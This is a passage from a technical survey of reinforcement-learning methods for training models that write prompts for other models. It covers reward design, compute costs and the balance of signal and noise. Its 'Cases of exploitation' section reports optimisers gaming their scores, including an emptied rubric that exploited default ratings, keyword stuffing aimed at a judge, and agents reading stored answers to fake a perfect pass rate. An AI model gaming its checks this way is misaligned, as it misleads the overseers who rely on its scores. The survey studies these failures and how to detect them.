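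This is also the oldest arrangement. RLPrompt (2022) trained a small network to generate prompts of a few tokens for one task at a time, and Xiao and colleagues describe its output as often ungrammatical. Batorski and colleagues measured an average of 63.92% for its published five-token prompts over seven classification tasks, against 80.42% for PRL's prompts. They did not retrain RLPrompt for a newer evaluator, so the result is stronger evidence about the old prompts than about the method. PRewrite (2024) trained a full language model to rewrite an existing prompt, which is close to what PRL does.

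This input message never changes, so the writer learns only one task. During training on that task, the rewards depend on the mistakes that the writer's prompt should correct. Singhal and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they say that such a writer works blind because it never observes those mistakes. Their criticism is fair for a new task, where no rewards are available.

GPS gives the writer a single observation along with the base prompt, so that it can tailor its prompt to that observation. Batorski and Swoboda also point out that a person with a new task often has no dataset to optimise a prompt on. Their writer trains on six datasets at once, so both the base prompt and the observation vary from step to step, but GRPO still compares prompts for the same input. The drawback is that the writer may leak the answer into its prompt, since a prompt that contains the right answer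 earns a high reward.

In Prompt-MII, the writer reads between 5 and 50 labelled examples from a dataset and writes an instruction for classifying the rest. Xiao and colleagues compute the reward on 20 other examples from the same dataset, so copying the visible ones into the prompt is not rewarded in itself. They trained the writer on 3,430 public datasets, so it has to learn how to turn examples into instructions instead of learning one task.

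The evaluation used 90 new datasets and measured macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. With Llama-3.1-8B as both writer and evaluator, and 20 examples given to the writer, training raised the score from 0.343 to 0.433. Skipping the writer and putting 100 examples directly into the evaluator's prompt scored 0.430, but took 11,531 tokens per prompt instead of 901. With Qwen2.5-7B, putting 100 examples in the prompt scored 0.482, higher than the trained writer's best score of 0.441. Giving the writer more examples did not always help. With Llama, its score fell to 0.405 when it was given 100, more than it had ever received in training.

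**Records of the evaluator's attempts.** The writer in RLPE reads ten *traces*, each containing a question, the evaluator's reasoning and final answer, the verdict and the correct answer. People improve prompts in a similar way, by looking at what went wrong. One prompt from a training run on hard reasoning problems bans phrases such as "I guess" and "it's too complex", apparently in response to traces where the evaluator gave up early.

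Giving the writer traces without training it is not enough. On Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles, an untrained writer improved on the baseline prompt by 5.5 points, while a trained writer with the same traces improved on it by 16.8. Singhal and colleagues report no training run without traces, so we can't tell how much of the trained writer's gain depends on them. Their writer also sees the correct answers to the ten questions that determine its reward. It is safer to separate the examples the writer reads from the examples used to score its prompt, as Prompt-MII does.

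**Past prompts and critiques.** Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, combine training with the kind of memory that search methods use. After each batch, a separate feedback model looks at the evaluator's failures and writes a critique of each prompt. A prompt enters the *experience buffer*, together with its reward and critiques, if its reward is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best in the batch:

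$$r_i \ge r_{\max} - \epsilon.$$

At the next step, the writer reads a sample $\mathcal{H}$ from this buffer along with the task description $c$, and produces a prompt $p \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c, \mathcal{H})$. Both the writer's weights and the text it reads therefore improve during training. This is meant to get past the slow start of reinforcement learning, when most prompts are poor and the writer can't tell from a score alone what to change.

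The buffer sped up training. On Dyck Languages, where the evaluator has to find the first mistake in reasoning about nested brackets, the writer converged in 102 steps with the buffer and 195 without it. On a task about ambiguous pronouns, it took 75 steps instead of 180. These counts leave out the extra model calls for the critiques. Final accuracy improved by only 2.57 and 2.91 points, and each test had fewer than 50 questions, so a single question was worth more than two points.

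Sayana and colleagues got their largest gain, from 52.50% to 90.12% on a logic task called Web of Lies, without using the buffer. They also left it out of their tool-use experiments. So the evidence supports using the buffer to train faster, but gives little reason to expect better final prompts. Singhal and colleagues similarly found gains of under three points on every benchmark when their trained writer revised its own prompts after seeing fresh traces.

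The instruction that surrounds the input can matter too. Xiao and colleagues tried two templates on untrained writers given 50 examples. Llama scored higher with the first template (0.354 against 0.301), and Qwen scored higher with the second (0.387 against 0.356). Training can make up for a weak instruction, but it can take more passes over the data. Asawa and colleagues trained a writer to discover how long each user likes a review to be. With a hint to consider length, the writer reached a reward of 0.941 after five passes. Without the hint, it reached 0.749 after five passes and needed up to 20 to reach 0.941.

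### Writers that advise on every query

In Advisor Models, the writer, called the advisor, produces short advice for each query, and the program adds it to the evaluator's input. Asawa and colleagues also built a version in which the evaluator makes a first attempt, the advisor comments on it, and the evaluator revises its answer. For software agents, which take many actions to fix a bug, the advisor reads what has happened so far and gives new advice every five actions.

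An untrained advisor can make a model perform worse. On a set of tax calculations, GPT-4.1 mini was right 64.8% of the time alone, 52.0% with comments from an untrained advisor, and 76.8% once the advisor was trained. The test had only 25 tax cases, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain. On software bugs, the untrained advisor cut the agent's average number of actions from 19.1 to 13.7, but the share of bugs fixed also fell, from 61.2% to 52.6%. With the trained advisor, the agent took 14.4 actions and fixed 61.2%.

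Writing a new text for each query is most useful when the right instruction depends on the query. In the test on review length, five users each preferred a different number of words, which the request never mentioned. Asawa and colleagues also tried a single prompt that listed all five preferences. The trained advisor did better, apparently because the evaluator followed one relevant piece of advice more reliably than a list from which it had to pick.

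*Prompt-R1* (Liu, Luo et al., 2025) goes further and trains a small model to hold a conversation with a large one. The small model first explains the question in a prompt and requests an answer. It then reasons about the reply and prompts the large model for a correction or a check, for as many turns as needed. The small model writes the final answer itself and is rewarded based on that answer. A higher score can therefore mean that it has become better at getting good answers from the large model, or better at judging and completing them.

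All of these designs cost more to run than a fixed prompt. These are the numbers of model outputs needed for one question:

| Design | From the writer | From the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt for the whole task (PRL, Prompt-MII, RLPE) | 0 | 1 |
| Advice before the answer | 1 | 1 |
| Advice on a first attempt | 1 | 2 |
| GPS, with $N$ prompts for each input | $N$ | $N$ |
| Prompt-R1, with $T$ turns | $T+1$ | $T$ |

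GPS generates several prompts per input so that it can take the answer the resulting outputs agree on most. In Prompt-R1, the later turns are also longer because both models reread the conversation. A fixed prompt also lets a server process the shared text once and reuse the result for every query, as Xiao and colleagues point out.

This overhead matters most for short tasks such as labelling reviews, where a second model call could double the cost. It matters less for agents. If the advisor gives advice at the start and then every five actions, it is called about three times in a run of 14 actions. The trained advisor saved 4.7 actions on average, each of which would have needed a call to the larger model.

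### Typical settings and hardware

Most of these writers have between four and nine billion parameters, and a single machine is enough to train them.

| System | Writer | Evaluator in training | Prompts per group | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRL | Qwen2.5-7B | Same model | 4 | 2 A100s, 48 hours per task |
| Prompt-MII | Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B | Same model as the writer | 5 | 8 H100s for about 48 hours, plus 4 for scoring |
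| Advisor Models | Mostly Qwen2.5-7B | Mostly GPT-4o mini | 8 | 8 H100s, plus paid calls to the evaluator |
| RLPE | Qwen3.5-9B | gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 5 B200s, 9–14 hours per benchmark |

The A100, H100 and B200 are successive generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips, so an hour on one is not directly comparable to an hour on another. GPS uses the same models, chips and training time as PRL, but one run covers all its tasks. Sayana and colleagues used Google's own chips to train Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to write prompts for the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash.

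PRL, GPS and RLPE save memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the writer's original weights unchanged. Learning rates, which set the size of each update, range from $10^{-6}$ in PRL to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ in GPS, although the two use the same writer and nearly the same algorithm. No published comparison justifies choosing one over the other. Prompt-MII, Advisor Models and RLPE all sample from the writer at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves its word probabilities unaltered. At a temperature of zero, the writer would produce the same prompt every time, and all the advantages would be zero.

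Much of the compute goes to running the evaluator. In RLPE, two of the five chips hold and update the writer, one generates its prompts, and the other two run the evaluator. A full run has 50 steps, each with 32 groups of eight prompts, for a total of 12,800 prompts. Testing each prompt on ten questions takes up to 128,000 evaluator answers. Asawa and colleagues considered a quarter as many calls too expensive with a frontier model. RLPE can make this many because its evaluator is a small open model running on its own chips.

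## Choosing the reward

GRPO makes prompts with higher rewards more likely, whatever the reward measures. If the reward also increases for things other than good answers, the prompt-writer learns to produce those too.

### The four parts in PRL and GPS

Batorski and colleagues add up four terms in PRL, and Batorski and Swoboda use the same sum in GPS:

$$R = R_{\text{token}} + R_{\text{structure}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{alignment}}.$$

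The first two terms reward the writer for putting the required markers around its reasoning and its finished prompt. In PRL, $R_{\text{token}}$ adds 0.1875 for each of the four markers that appears exactly once, up to a total of 0.75. $R_{\text{structure}}$ adds another 0.75 if the whole output follows the pattern exactly.

The other two terms depend on the evaluator's answers, and the program averages them over the inputs. In classification, $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 when the answer is one of the allowed labels, and $R_{\text{alignment}}$ is 1 when the label is correct. Suppose the evaluator labels ten film reviews under one prompt. Nine answers are valid labels, and seven of those are correct. The tenth is a full sentence, which scores 0 on both terms even if its verdict is right. The evaluator's part of the reward is $0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6$. If the writer also used its markers properly, the total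 is 3.1 out of a possible 3.5.

Other tasks need other definitions:

| Task | Format | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, multiple choice | 1 for an allowed option | 1 for the correct option |
| Maths (GPS) | 1 for the expected type of answer, such as an integer | 1 for the correct answer |
| Programming (GPS) | None | 2 if the function has the right name and passes every unit test |
| Summarising (PRL) | None | Average of three ROUGE scores |
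| Simplifying sentences (PRL) | None | SARI |

ROUGE measures how much a summary overlaps with a human-written one. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. SARI compares a simplified sentence with both the original and human simplifications, and scores what the model added, deleted and kept.

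Format points are useful early in training. If four prompts lead to equally few correct answers, they may still differ in how many valid answers they produce, which gives GRPO a difference in reward to learn from. But format points can also favor the wrong prompt. Take ten reviews, five of them positive. A prompt that makes the evaluator answer "positive" every time scores $1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5$. A second prompt leads the evaluator to label seven reviews correctly and answer the other three in sentences, which scores $0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4$. The first prompt scores higher, although it makes the evaluator ignore the reviews.

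The points for markers can have a similar effect. An output that lacks the marker that closes its reasoning loses 0.94 points, so it would score only 2.56 even if its prompt got every review right, less than the 3.1 for the well-formed output with seven correct labels. This problem disappears once every output in the group has its markers.

### Accuracy alone

Singhal and colleagues use a simpler reward in RLPE. A prompt's reward is the evaluator's accuracy on ten questions when using it. If the writer's output is malformed, the reward is a fixed −0.1 and the evaluator is not run. Under this rule, the prompt that always produces "positive" would receive 0.5 and the better prompt 0.7.

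With the penalty, an unusable output scores just below a usable prompt that produces no correct answers. It makes sense to keep the penalty small, because a single malformed output scored at −10 would inflate the group's standard deviation so much that differences in accuracy between the other prompts would barely affect their advantages. But if the other seven prompts in a group of eight all score zero, the size of the penalty makes no difference under standard GRPO. The malformed output gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get 0.38 each, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 10. This makes well-formed prompts more likely even when they are useless, so the writer can learn its output format without a separate reward for it.

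This reward only works where a program can check the answers. It also gives a prompt no credit for bringing the evaluator closer to a correct answer when the answer is still wrong.

### Exact match, overlap and probability

Many questions have short answers that can be worded in several ways. *Exact match* pays 1 if the answer is identical to a reference answer, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. *Word-level F1* gives partial credit. In the definition that *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) uses, $G$ is the set of words in the answer and $T$ is the set in the reference. The formula simplifies to

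$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|G \cap T|}{|G| + |T|}.$$

If the reference is "Jane Campion", the answer "The director was Jane Campion" gets a token-level F1 score of $4/7 \approx 0.57$, while exact match gives it zero. But the wrong answer "Jane Austen" gets an F1 score of 0.50, almost as much as the correct sentence.

*PRewrite* (Kong, Amba Hombaiah and colleagues, 2024) compared these rewards by training a writer with each one. Both the writer and the evaluator were Google's PaLM 2-S. The table shows test accuracy on AG News (news topics) and SST-2 (film reviews), and exact match on Natural Questions (factual questions).

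| Reward in training | AG News | SST-2 | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training (initial prompt) | 76.9 | 96.3 | 24.1 |
| Accuracy or exact match | 84.5 | 96.5 | 29.3 |
| Word-level F1 | 84.5 | 96.6 | 30.6 |
| Perplexity of the right answer | 60.1 | 95.8 | 12.7 |
| Perplexity and F1 together | 84.2 | 96.5 | 32.3 |

Perplexity measures how unlikely the right answer is under the evaluator, so a lower value is better. Training on perplexity alone produced worse prompts than the initial ones on all three datasets. Kong and colleagues explain that perplexity has no direct link to the final metric. For example, a prompt might make "Jane Campion" ten times more likely but still leave a full sentence as the most likely output, so exact match stays at zero.

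Adding perplexity to F1 gave the best result on Natural Questions, three points above using exact match as the reward. With 3,610 test questions, the choice of questions alone would rarely produce a gap that large, although variation between training runs could also contribute. On the two classification tasks, all the rewards except perplexity alone did about equally well. That supports starting with the metric you ultimately care about and adding a finer signal only if training stalls.

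Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) warned in *RLPROMPT* that a writer rewarded for the probability of the correct label may find prompts that push one label for every input. They instead based the reward on the gap between the correct label's probability and that of its strongest rival, multiplied by 200 if the gap was positive and 180 if it was negative. Over five runs on each of two datasets, this reward led to good prompts more consistently.

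The formula doesn't fully remove the problem, though. Suppose one prompt gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on a positive review and 0.10 on a negative one, while another gives it 0.52 on both. The first prompt gets only one review right, but its average reward is $(196 - 144)/2 = 26$, compared with 8 for the second, which gets both right. A fixed bonus for each correct answer would be safer.

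Deng and colleagues also rescaled the rewards for each input, as GRPO later did, because some sentences earn high rewards under almost any prompt. Without this rescaling, training easily collapsed in their experiments on changing the style of a text.

Overlap metrics can also reward copying. Suppose the evaluator has to simplify "The committee approved the proposal, notwithstanding several objections", and the reference only replaces "notwithstanding" with "despite". An unchanged copy of the original scores an F1 of 0.86, while "The group said yes to the plan, although some people disagreed" is simpler but scores only 0.12. A prompt-writer could therefore raise its reward by telling the evaluator to change as little as possible. SARI reduces this incentive because an unchanged copy gets no credit for additions or deletions. ROUGE doesn't penalize a summary for copying whole phrases from the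 source.

### Ratings from a judge model

A judge model can accept a correct answer in any wording. *TAPR* (Savolainen, Bastianelli and colleagues) trained small prompt-writing models with two kinds of rating. For question answering and summarising, judges compared the evaluator's answer with the reference. They also rated the prompt itself from 0 to 5 on whether it kept the base prompt's meaning and followed common advice on prompt writing. The two ratings had equal weight, and each was the average of scores from two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

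The reward seems to affect what kind of prompt the writer produces. PRewrite and TAPR both started from "Answer the question" on Natural Questions. PRewrite used exact match as the reward, and its prompt limited answers to 15 words. TAPR's best prompt called for a paragraph of about 50–75 words or a bulleted list, with supporting evidence. Such an answer can satisfy a judge but would score zero on exact match. The two projects used different models, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

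The judge seems reliable for question answering. Savolainen and colleagues checked 100 judgements on Natural Questions and found one mistake. Summaries are harder to judge. With Llama-3.2-3B as the writer, GPT-4o-mini's average score for news summaries fell from 3.794 out of 5 before training to 3.435 after, but when it compared the two sets directly, it preferred the trained writer's summaries 67% of the time. It also favoured whichever summary came second. In one comparison with the initial prompt, the trained writer's summaries won 18% of the time when shown first and 73% when shown second.

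GPT-4o-mini was one of the two judges in training and the only judge in most of the final tests. If the writer had learned to exploit that judge's preferences, the test scores would have risen too.

**Rating the prompt.** Rating a prompt doesn't require running the evaluator, so it gives the writer feedback even when every prompt leads to the same answers. Without this rating, TAPR's writer barely changed the initial prompts. With it, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 59.2% on Natural Questions and from 82.8% to 83.6% on GSM8K. Each figure comes from one training run and 1,000 test questions, so differences this small could be due to chance. Savolainen and colleagues acknowledge that much of the increase in reward may come from prompts that fit the quality criteria more closely rather than from better answers.

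The rating was also supposed to stop the writer from changing the task, but it did not always do so. In one run on news articles, the final prompt asked for a family-friendly joke, and the evaluator told jokes instead of summarising the articles.

Learned scorers can replace reference answers. In *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022) rewarded a writer for attractive images that matched the user's request. Their relevance term was $\min(20c - 5.6,\, 0)$, where $c$ is a similarity score between image and request. It lowers the reward when $c$ is below 0.28 and adds nothing for a closer match.

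On one set of user requests, training raised the average aesthetic score from 5.47 to 6.26, while relevance fell from 0.28 to 0.26. The formula subtracts about 0.4 points for the drop in relevance and adds 0.79 for the more attractive images, so the writer gets a higher reward by drifting slightly away from the request. Hao and colleagues noticed that very long prompts sometimes produced pleasing but misleading images, and they varied the length limit during training to discourage them.

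### Cases of exploitation

Recent studies have found prompt optimisers gaming their scores. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) tested two search methods, TextGrad and their own PrefPO, on 148 requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. Both methods rewrote each request so that GPT-4o would meet the conditions more often. A rewrite might ask for 450 words when the user wanted at least 300, which makes the check easier to pass but changes the request.

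A separate judge flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's for gaming the criteria. It also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimised requests, so some flags are probably false alarms. The pass rates were nearly equal, at 84.5% for TextGrad and 82.4% for PrefPO, so they would not have revealed the difference in gaming.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an odder failure, in which an optimiser replaced an entire rubric with a placeholder. The optimiser was rewriting instructions for a model that rated code from 1 to 5, with the aim of matching expert ratings. Without the rubric, the model wrote prose that contained no ratings, and the scoring program filled in a 3 for each missing rating. Because 3 was closer to the experts' average than the model's earlier ratings were, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program accepted the placeholder as an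 improvement. RLPE handles malformed output more safely, because a missing result can never beat a real one. In another of Wahi's systems, the optimiser packed written explanations with keywords that the judge favoured.

Using several judges may not help much. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studied models trained against judges that had no reference answers. Their answers became more persuasive without becoming more accurate, and their errors also fooled judges from other model families. TAPR's judges had references when they rated answers, which makes this problem less likely, but no reference exists for rating a prompt.

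PrefPO and Wahi's systems both use untrained models to search for prompts. There is less direct evidence about trained prompt-writers, but the same incentive applies, and a training run can score thousands of prompts, giving the model many chances to find a flaw in the scoring.

### What data each reward needs

| Reward | Needed besides the inputs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact correctness | Correct answers or unit tests | Rejects good answers in the wrong form |
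| Overlap (F1, ROUGE, SARI) | Reference texts | Can favour copying and familiar wording |
| Probability of the right answer | Correct answers and the evaluator's token probabilities | Doesn't measure what the evaluator actually writes |
| Judge's rating of the answer | Written criteria, preferably with reference answers | Can favour persuasive answers |
| Rating of the prompt | The base prompt and written criteria | Can favour polished prompts that don't help |

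The amount of labelled data varies greatly. RLPrompt used 16 training examples per class, while PRewrite used about 60,000 to 108,000 per dataset in the reward comparison. References can come from existing text instead of paid annotators. *Learning to Rewrite Prompts for Personalized Text Generation* (2023) rewarded a prompt-writing model for overlap with documents the user had written.

Some tasks may not need labels during optimisation. PrefPO performed almost as well without labels as with them on six of nine reasoning tasks, with GPT-5 comparing the answers. Testing whether the final prompt works still requires labels.

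### What shows up in the logs

The total reward can rise without any improvement in accuracy. Suppose a PRL run starts with 1.2 points for the writer's markers, 0.5 for valid labels and 0.5 for correct ones. Later they are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. The total has risen from 2.2 to 3.0, but accuracy hasn't changed. Logging each term separately shows this, and a count of the evaluator's labels would show whether it now gives the same one every time.

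Other rewards leave different traces:

- With an overlap metric, answers share more and more long phrases with the source text.
- With a judge, ratings rise while accuracy on a small set of labelled questions stays flat. Answers may also get longer or repeat certain keywords.
- With a rating of the prompt, that rating approaches its maximum while the score for answers stays where it was.
- With a scoring program that fills in defaults, the share of answers it can't read goes up.

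Wahi's system warns when the pass rate rises on training cases but not on held-out ones. This can catch a prompt that fits particular examples too closely, but it usually misses a flaw in the scoring, which tends to affect both sets. The empty rubric would probably have lowered the error on new code too, because the program would have filled in the same 3s.

A second measure, which plays no part in training, is therefore more useful. This could be a different judge, exact answers for a few hundred questions, or a person who regularly reads some of the highest-scoring prompts and the answers they produce. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) likewise calls for evidence of quality that is independent of the optimised score. Wahi also plants test cases that no system can pass legitimately, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. In one of his projects, agents had reached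 a 100% pass rate by reading stored answers, when their true rate was 68%.

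## Choosing how much to sample and which prompt to keep

Each reward is only an estimate of a prompt's accuracy. If the evaluator labels seven of ten film reviews correctly under a prompt, the prompt's accuracy over all reviews could easily be 60% or 80%. GRPO reinforces a prompt with a high score even if the score was lucky. More evaluator answers give a better estimate, but generating them takes much of the compute used in training. Luck also affects which of the writer's many prompts someone picks at the end of a run.

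### The size of a training step

Gao and colleagues describe the testing in each step with three numbers. The writer samples $N$ prompts, the program tries each prompt on $K$ task inputs, and the evaluator answers each input $M$ times. One step therefore takes $N \times K \times M$ answers.

Their first runs used 16 prompts and all 30 questions from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Even with two answers per question ($M = 2$), each step required 960 answers of up to 16,384 tokens each. They report that collecting rewards took about 1,400 seconds per step, with three H100 chips running the evaluator.

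In RLPE, Singhal and colleagues set $N$ to 8 and $K$ to 10, and run 32 such groups in every step. GPS usually tests a prompt only on its own observation, so $K$ is 1.

Doubling any of the three numbers adds the same amount of compute, but the effects differ. A larger $N$ gives GRPO more prompts to compare. A larger $M$ reduces the randomness from the evaluator sampling its words. A larger $K$ makes the score cover more of the task.

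### Separating luck from quality

The simplest case has one input, so $K = 1$. Let $a_n$ be the probability that the evaluator answers it correctly under prompt $n$, and let $\hat a_n$ be the share of correct answers among the $M$ that the program collects. The observed share is $a_n$ on average, with a variance of $a_n(1-a_n)/M$. GRPO learns from the spread of these observed scores within a group:

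$$V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \hat a_n^2 \;-\; \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \hat a_n\Big)^2.$$

The expected square of a random quantity is its variance plus the square of its mean. Applying this to both terms, and writing $\bar a$ for the average of the true probabilities, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V] = \Big(\frac{1}{N}-\frac{1}{N^2}\Big)\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{a_n(1-a_n)}{M} \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n^2 - \bar a^2.$$

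Tidying up both parts produces the result that Gao and colleagues use:

$$\mathbb{E}[V] = \underbrace{\frac{N-1}{N^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{a_n(1-a_n)}{M}}_{\text{noise}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(a_n-\bar a)^2}_{\text{signal}}.$$

Increasing $M$ reduces the noise from the evaluator's random answers but doesn't change the signal, which comes from real differences between the prompts.

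Suppose the evaluator answers a question correctly 60% of the time under one prompt and 50% under another, and the program collects one answer under each prompt. The noise is $\tfrac14(0.24 + 0.25) = 0.1225$. The average success rate is 0.55, so the signal is $\tfrac12(0.05^2 + 0.05^2) = 0.0025$. The noise is 49 times larger than the signal, so the program would need 49 answers per prompt to make them equal.

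When two prompts' expected scores differ by ten points and each prompt is scored on one answer, the better prompt scores higher 30% of the time, the worse one scores higher 20% of the time, and they tie the other half of the time. With 49 answers each, the better prompt scores higher about 84% of the time, and reaching 98% takes about 196 answers each. Ten points is a large gap for this field, so the rewards in a typical group are weak evidence of which prompt is best.

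Training can still work with far fewer answers, because random errors in the scores average out over many steps, while the better kind of prompt has a small advantage at every step. In RLPE, a score from ten single answers has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, yet the writer improves, probably because each step pools 32 groups. Noise mainly slows training, but it can slow it so much that a run ends before anything has changed.

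Gao and colleagues measured the signal and the noise by sampling 16 prompts from an untrained writer and collecting 128 answers per prompt for each question. The signal was larger than the noise on IFBench, a test of following exact constraints on the output, but smaller on AIME. Consistent with this, training helped more on IFBench, where a prompt from before training scored 34.69% and one from step 500 scored 38.61%. The corresponding AIME scores were 45.21% and 46.15%, and the training reward on AIME stayed flat throughout.

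They then trained on ten AIME questions one at a time, with 32 answers per prompt. Training raised a question's success rate more when that rate had varied more between prompts at the start. Better prompts can therefore help on some AIME questions, even though training on all 30 together brought no improvement.

### Why more questions can weaken the signal

With several questions, a prompt's score is an average over all of them. If $a_{nk}$ is the success probability of prompt $n$ on question $k$, the noise becomes

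$$\frac{N-1}{N^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K^2 M}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_{nk}(1-a_{nk}),$$

which shrinks in proportion to $1/(KM)$. Doubling the number of questions therefore reduces the noise as much as doubling the number of answers to each one. The signal keeps its form, but each $a_n$ is now an average over questions, and averaging can remove real differences.

Suppose prompt A succeeds 80% of the time on one question and 40% on another, while prompt B does the reverse. On either question alone, the signal is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, which is 16 times stronger than in the previous example. Over both questions, each prompt averages 60% and the signal is zero. The prompts are equally good overall, so sampling more answers can't identify a better one.

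With $M$ fixed, the effect of adding questions depends on whether they favour the same prompts:

| Which prompts do the questions favour? | Signal | Noise | Signal divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same ones | Stays the same | Falls as $1/K$ | Rises with $K$ |
| Unrelated ones | Falls as $1/K$ | Falls as $1/K$ | Stays the same |
| Often opposite ones | Falls faster than $1/K$ | Falls as $1/K$ | Falls |

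Gao and colleagues found that the ratio of signal to noise fell on AIME as they added questions and stayed constant on IFBench. They conclude that IFBench is homogeneous, meaning that a prompt that helps with one question tends to help with the others. The constant ratio suggests a weaker conclusion, because unrelated questions would keep the ratio constant and a shared preference for certain prompts should make it rise. IFBench is still the easier case, since adding questions there makes the score cover more of the task without weakening the signal relative to the noise. But the number of answers grows with $K$. If the budget $K \times M$ is fixed, the ratio falls unless the questions largely agree on which prompts are better.

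The formula also takes the $K$ questions as given, so "signal" means a real difference on those questions, which may not be a real difference on the task. Even a single question with a very strong signal can train the writer to do something that is useless on other questions.

### Training on two questions

The method that Gao and colleagues call p1 looks for a few questions that separate good prompts from bad ones. It works in four steps:

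1. Sample $N$ prompts from the untrained writer and collect many answers to every training question under each.
2. For every possible subset of a chosen size, by default two questions, compute each prompt's average score and the variance of those averages across prompts.
3. Estimate the noise from the observed success rates and subtract it.
4. Train the writer as usual, using only the subset with the largest remaining variance.

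Without the subtraction, the method would select mostly questions that the evaluator gets right about half the time, because $a(1-a)$ is largest at 0.5 and randomness in the answers alone would make the scores vary most there. Dividing the signal by the noise would instead select mostly very easy or very hard questions, where the noise is close to zero. Step 2 averages within each subset, so two questions that favour opposite prompts cancel out and the pair ranks low.

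Thirty questions form 435 pairs, but checking them all requires no further answers because the program reuses those from step 1. With 16 prompts and 128 answers per prompt for each question, as in the variance measurements, step 1 requires 61,440 answers, the same number as 120 training steps with two questions and $M = 16$.

In the main comparison, Gao and colleagues kept $K \times M$ roughly constant, so that smaller subsets got more answers per question. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as both the prompt writer and the evaluator.

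| Training questions | $M$ | Rise in training accuracy (points) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AIME 2024, tested on AIME 2025** | | | |
| No training | – | – | 47.03 |
| All 30 | 1 | 0 | 47.24 |
| Four | 8 | 4 | 48.23 |
| Two (numbers 1 and 23) | 16 | 21 | 54.01 |
| Two (numbers 17 and 27) | 16 | 9 | 50.10 |
| One (number 23) | 32 | 7 | 47.81 |
| One (number 25) | 32 | 7 | 44.95 |
| **IFBench** | | | |
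| No training | – | – | 35.03 |
| All 64 | 2 | 15 | 39.46 |
| Sixteen | 8 | 18 | 37.41 |
| Four | 32 | 25 | 35.71 |
| One | 128 | 38 | 35.37 |

On AIME, using two questions worked far better than using 30. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so a seven-point gain is about two more correct answers, but each score averages 64 answers per question. The same prompt also gained 7.9 points on AIME 2026 and 4.7 and 1.5 points on two rounds of another competition, HMMT. The result depends on which pair of questions is used and on the evaluator model. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the best pair raised AIME 2025 accuracy only from 35.63% to 36.98%.

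The prompts may explain why so little data could be enough. The most successful one tells the evaluator to write out all its unedited thoughts, including doubts, dead ends and backtracking, before it answers. The prompt from the other pair tells it to reason like a slow, confused person who makes wrong guesses, and still gained three points. Both probably help by making the evaluator write more before it answers, which could be useful on almost any hard maths question. Qwen3-1.7B ran in a mode that already produces long reasoning, which may be why it gained less.

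On IFBench, the order is reversed. Smaller subsets produced larger gains in training accuracy but smaller gains in test accuracy. With one question, training accuracy rose by 38 points and test accuracy by only 0.34. IFBench covers many separate constraints, such as using a keyword exactly once or avoiding capital letters, and a few questions can include only a few of them.

A rise in training accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to the right subset. Choosing by it would have selected the best pair on AIME, but also the single question on IFBench. Measuring signal and noise before training is more useful. If the signal on the full set is clear, there is little reason to drop any questions. If the noise is much larger than the signal, training on a small subset may be the only way to make progress, and the resulting prompt needs to be tested on other questions. Gao and colleagues do not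 establish when success on a subset carries over to the whole task, and their analysis covers only rewards of 0 or 1.

The filter may also suit reinforcement learning better than search. GEPA scored 46.87% on AIME 2025 with the 30 questions split evenly between feedback and selection, 46.72% with the best pair used for feedback, and 46.35% with that pair used for selection.

### A filter that keeps more of the data

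RLPE's filter leaves about a thousand questions per benchmark instead of two. To find questions that good prompts help with, Singhal and colleagues took a few prompts that had done well in early experiments and a few that had done badly, and ran every training question five or six times under each set. They kept the questions with more correct answers under the good prompts than under the bad ones.

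RLPE's filter drops questions that the evaluator always gets right or always gets wrong, because they produce a tie. It also drops questions on which the weaker prompts do better, which p1 could keep. The filter therefore removes some of the disagreement between questions as well as the uninformative questions. It needs known good and bad prompts in advance, while p1 needs only the untrained writer.

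The filter lets through many questions that don't belong. If the evaluator gets a question right half the time under any prompt, then with five runs per set, the two counts tie about 25% of the time. The good prompts come out ahead by luck in half of the remaining cases, so the question passes about 38% of the time. More runs would hardly change this, because they mainly make ties rarer. Requiring a minimum gap between the two rates would help more.

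Such questions add noise to the reward without biasing it, so a lenient filter does limited harm. A filter as strict as p1's can leave out most of what the task requires. Singhal and colleagues published no run on unfiltered data, so we don't know how much of RLPE's gains came from the filter. They left the validation and test sets unfiltered, which is essential because a test made up only of sensitive questions would exaggerate how much prompts matter.

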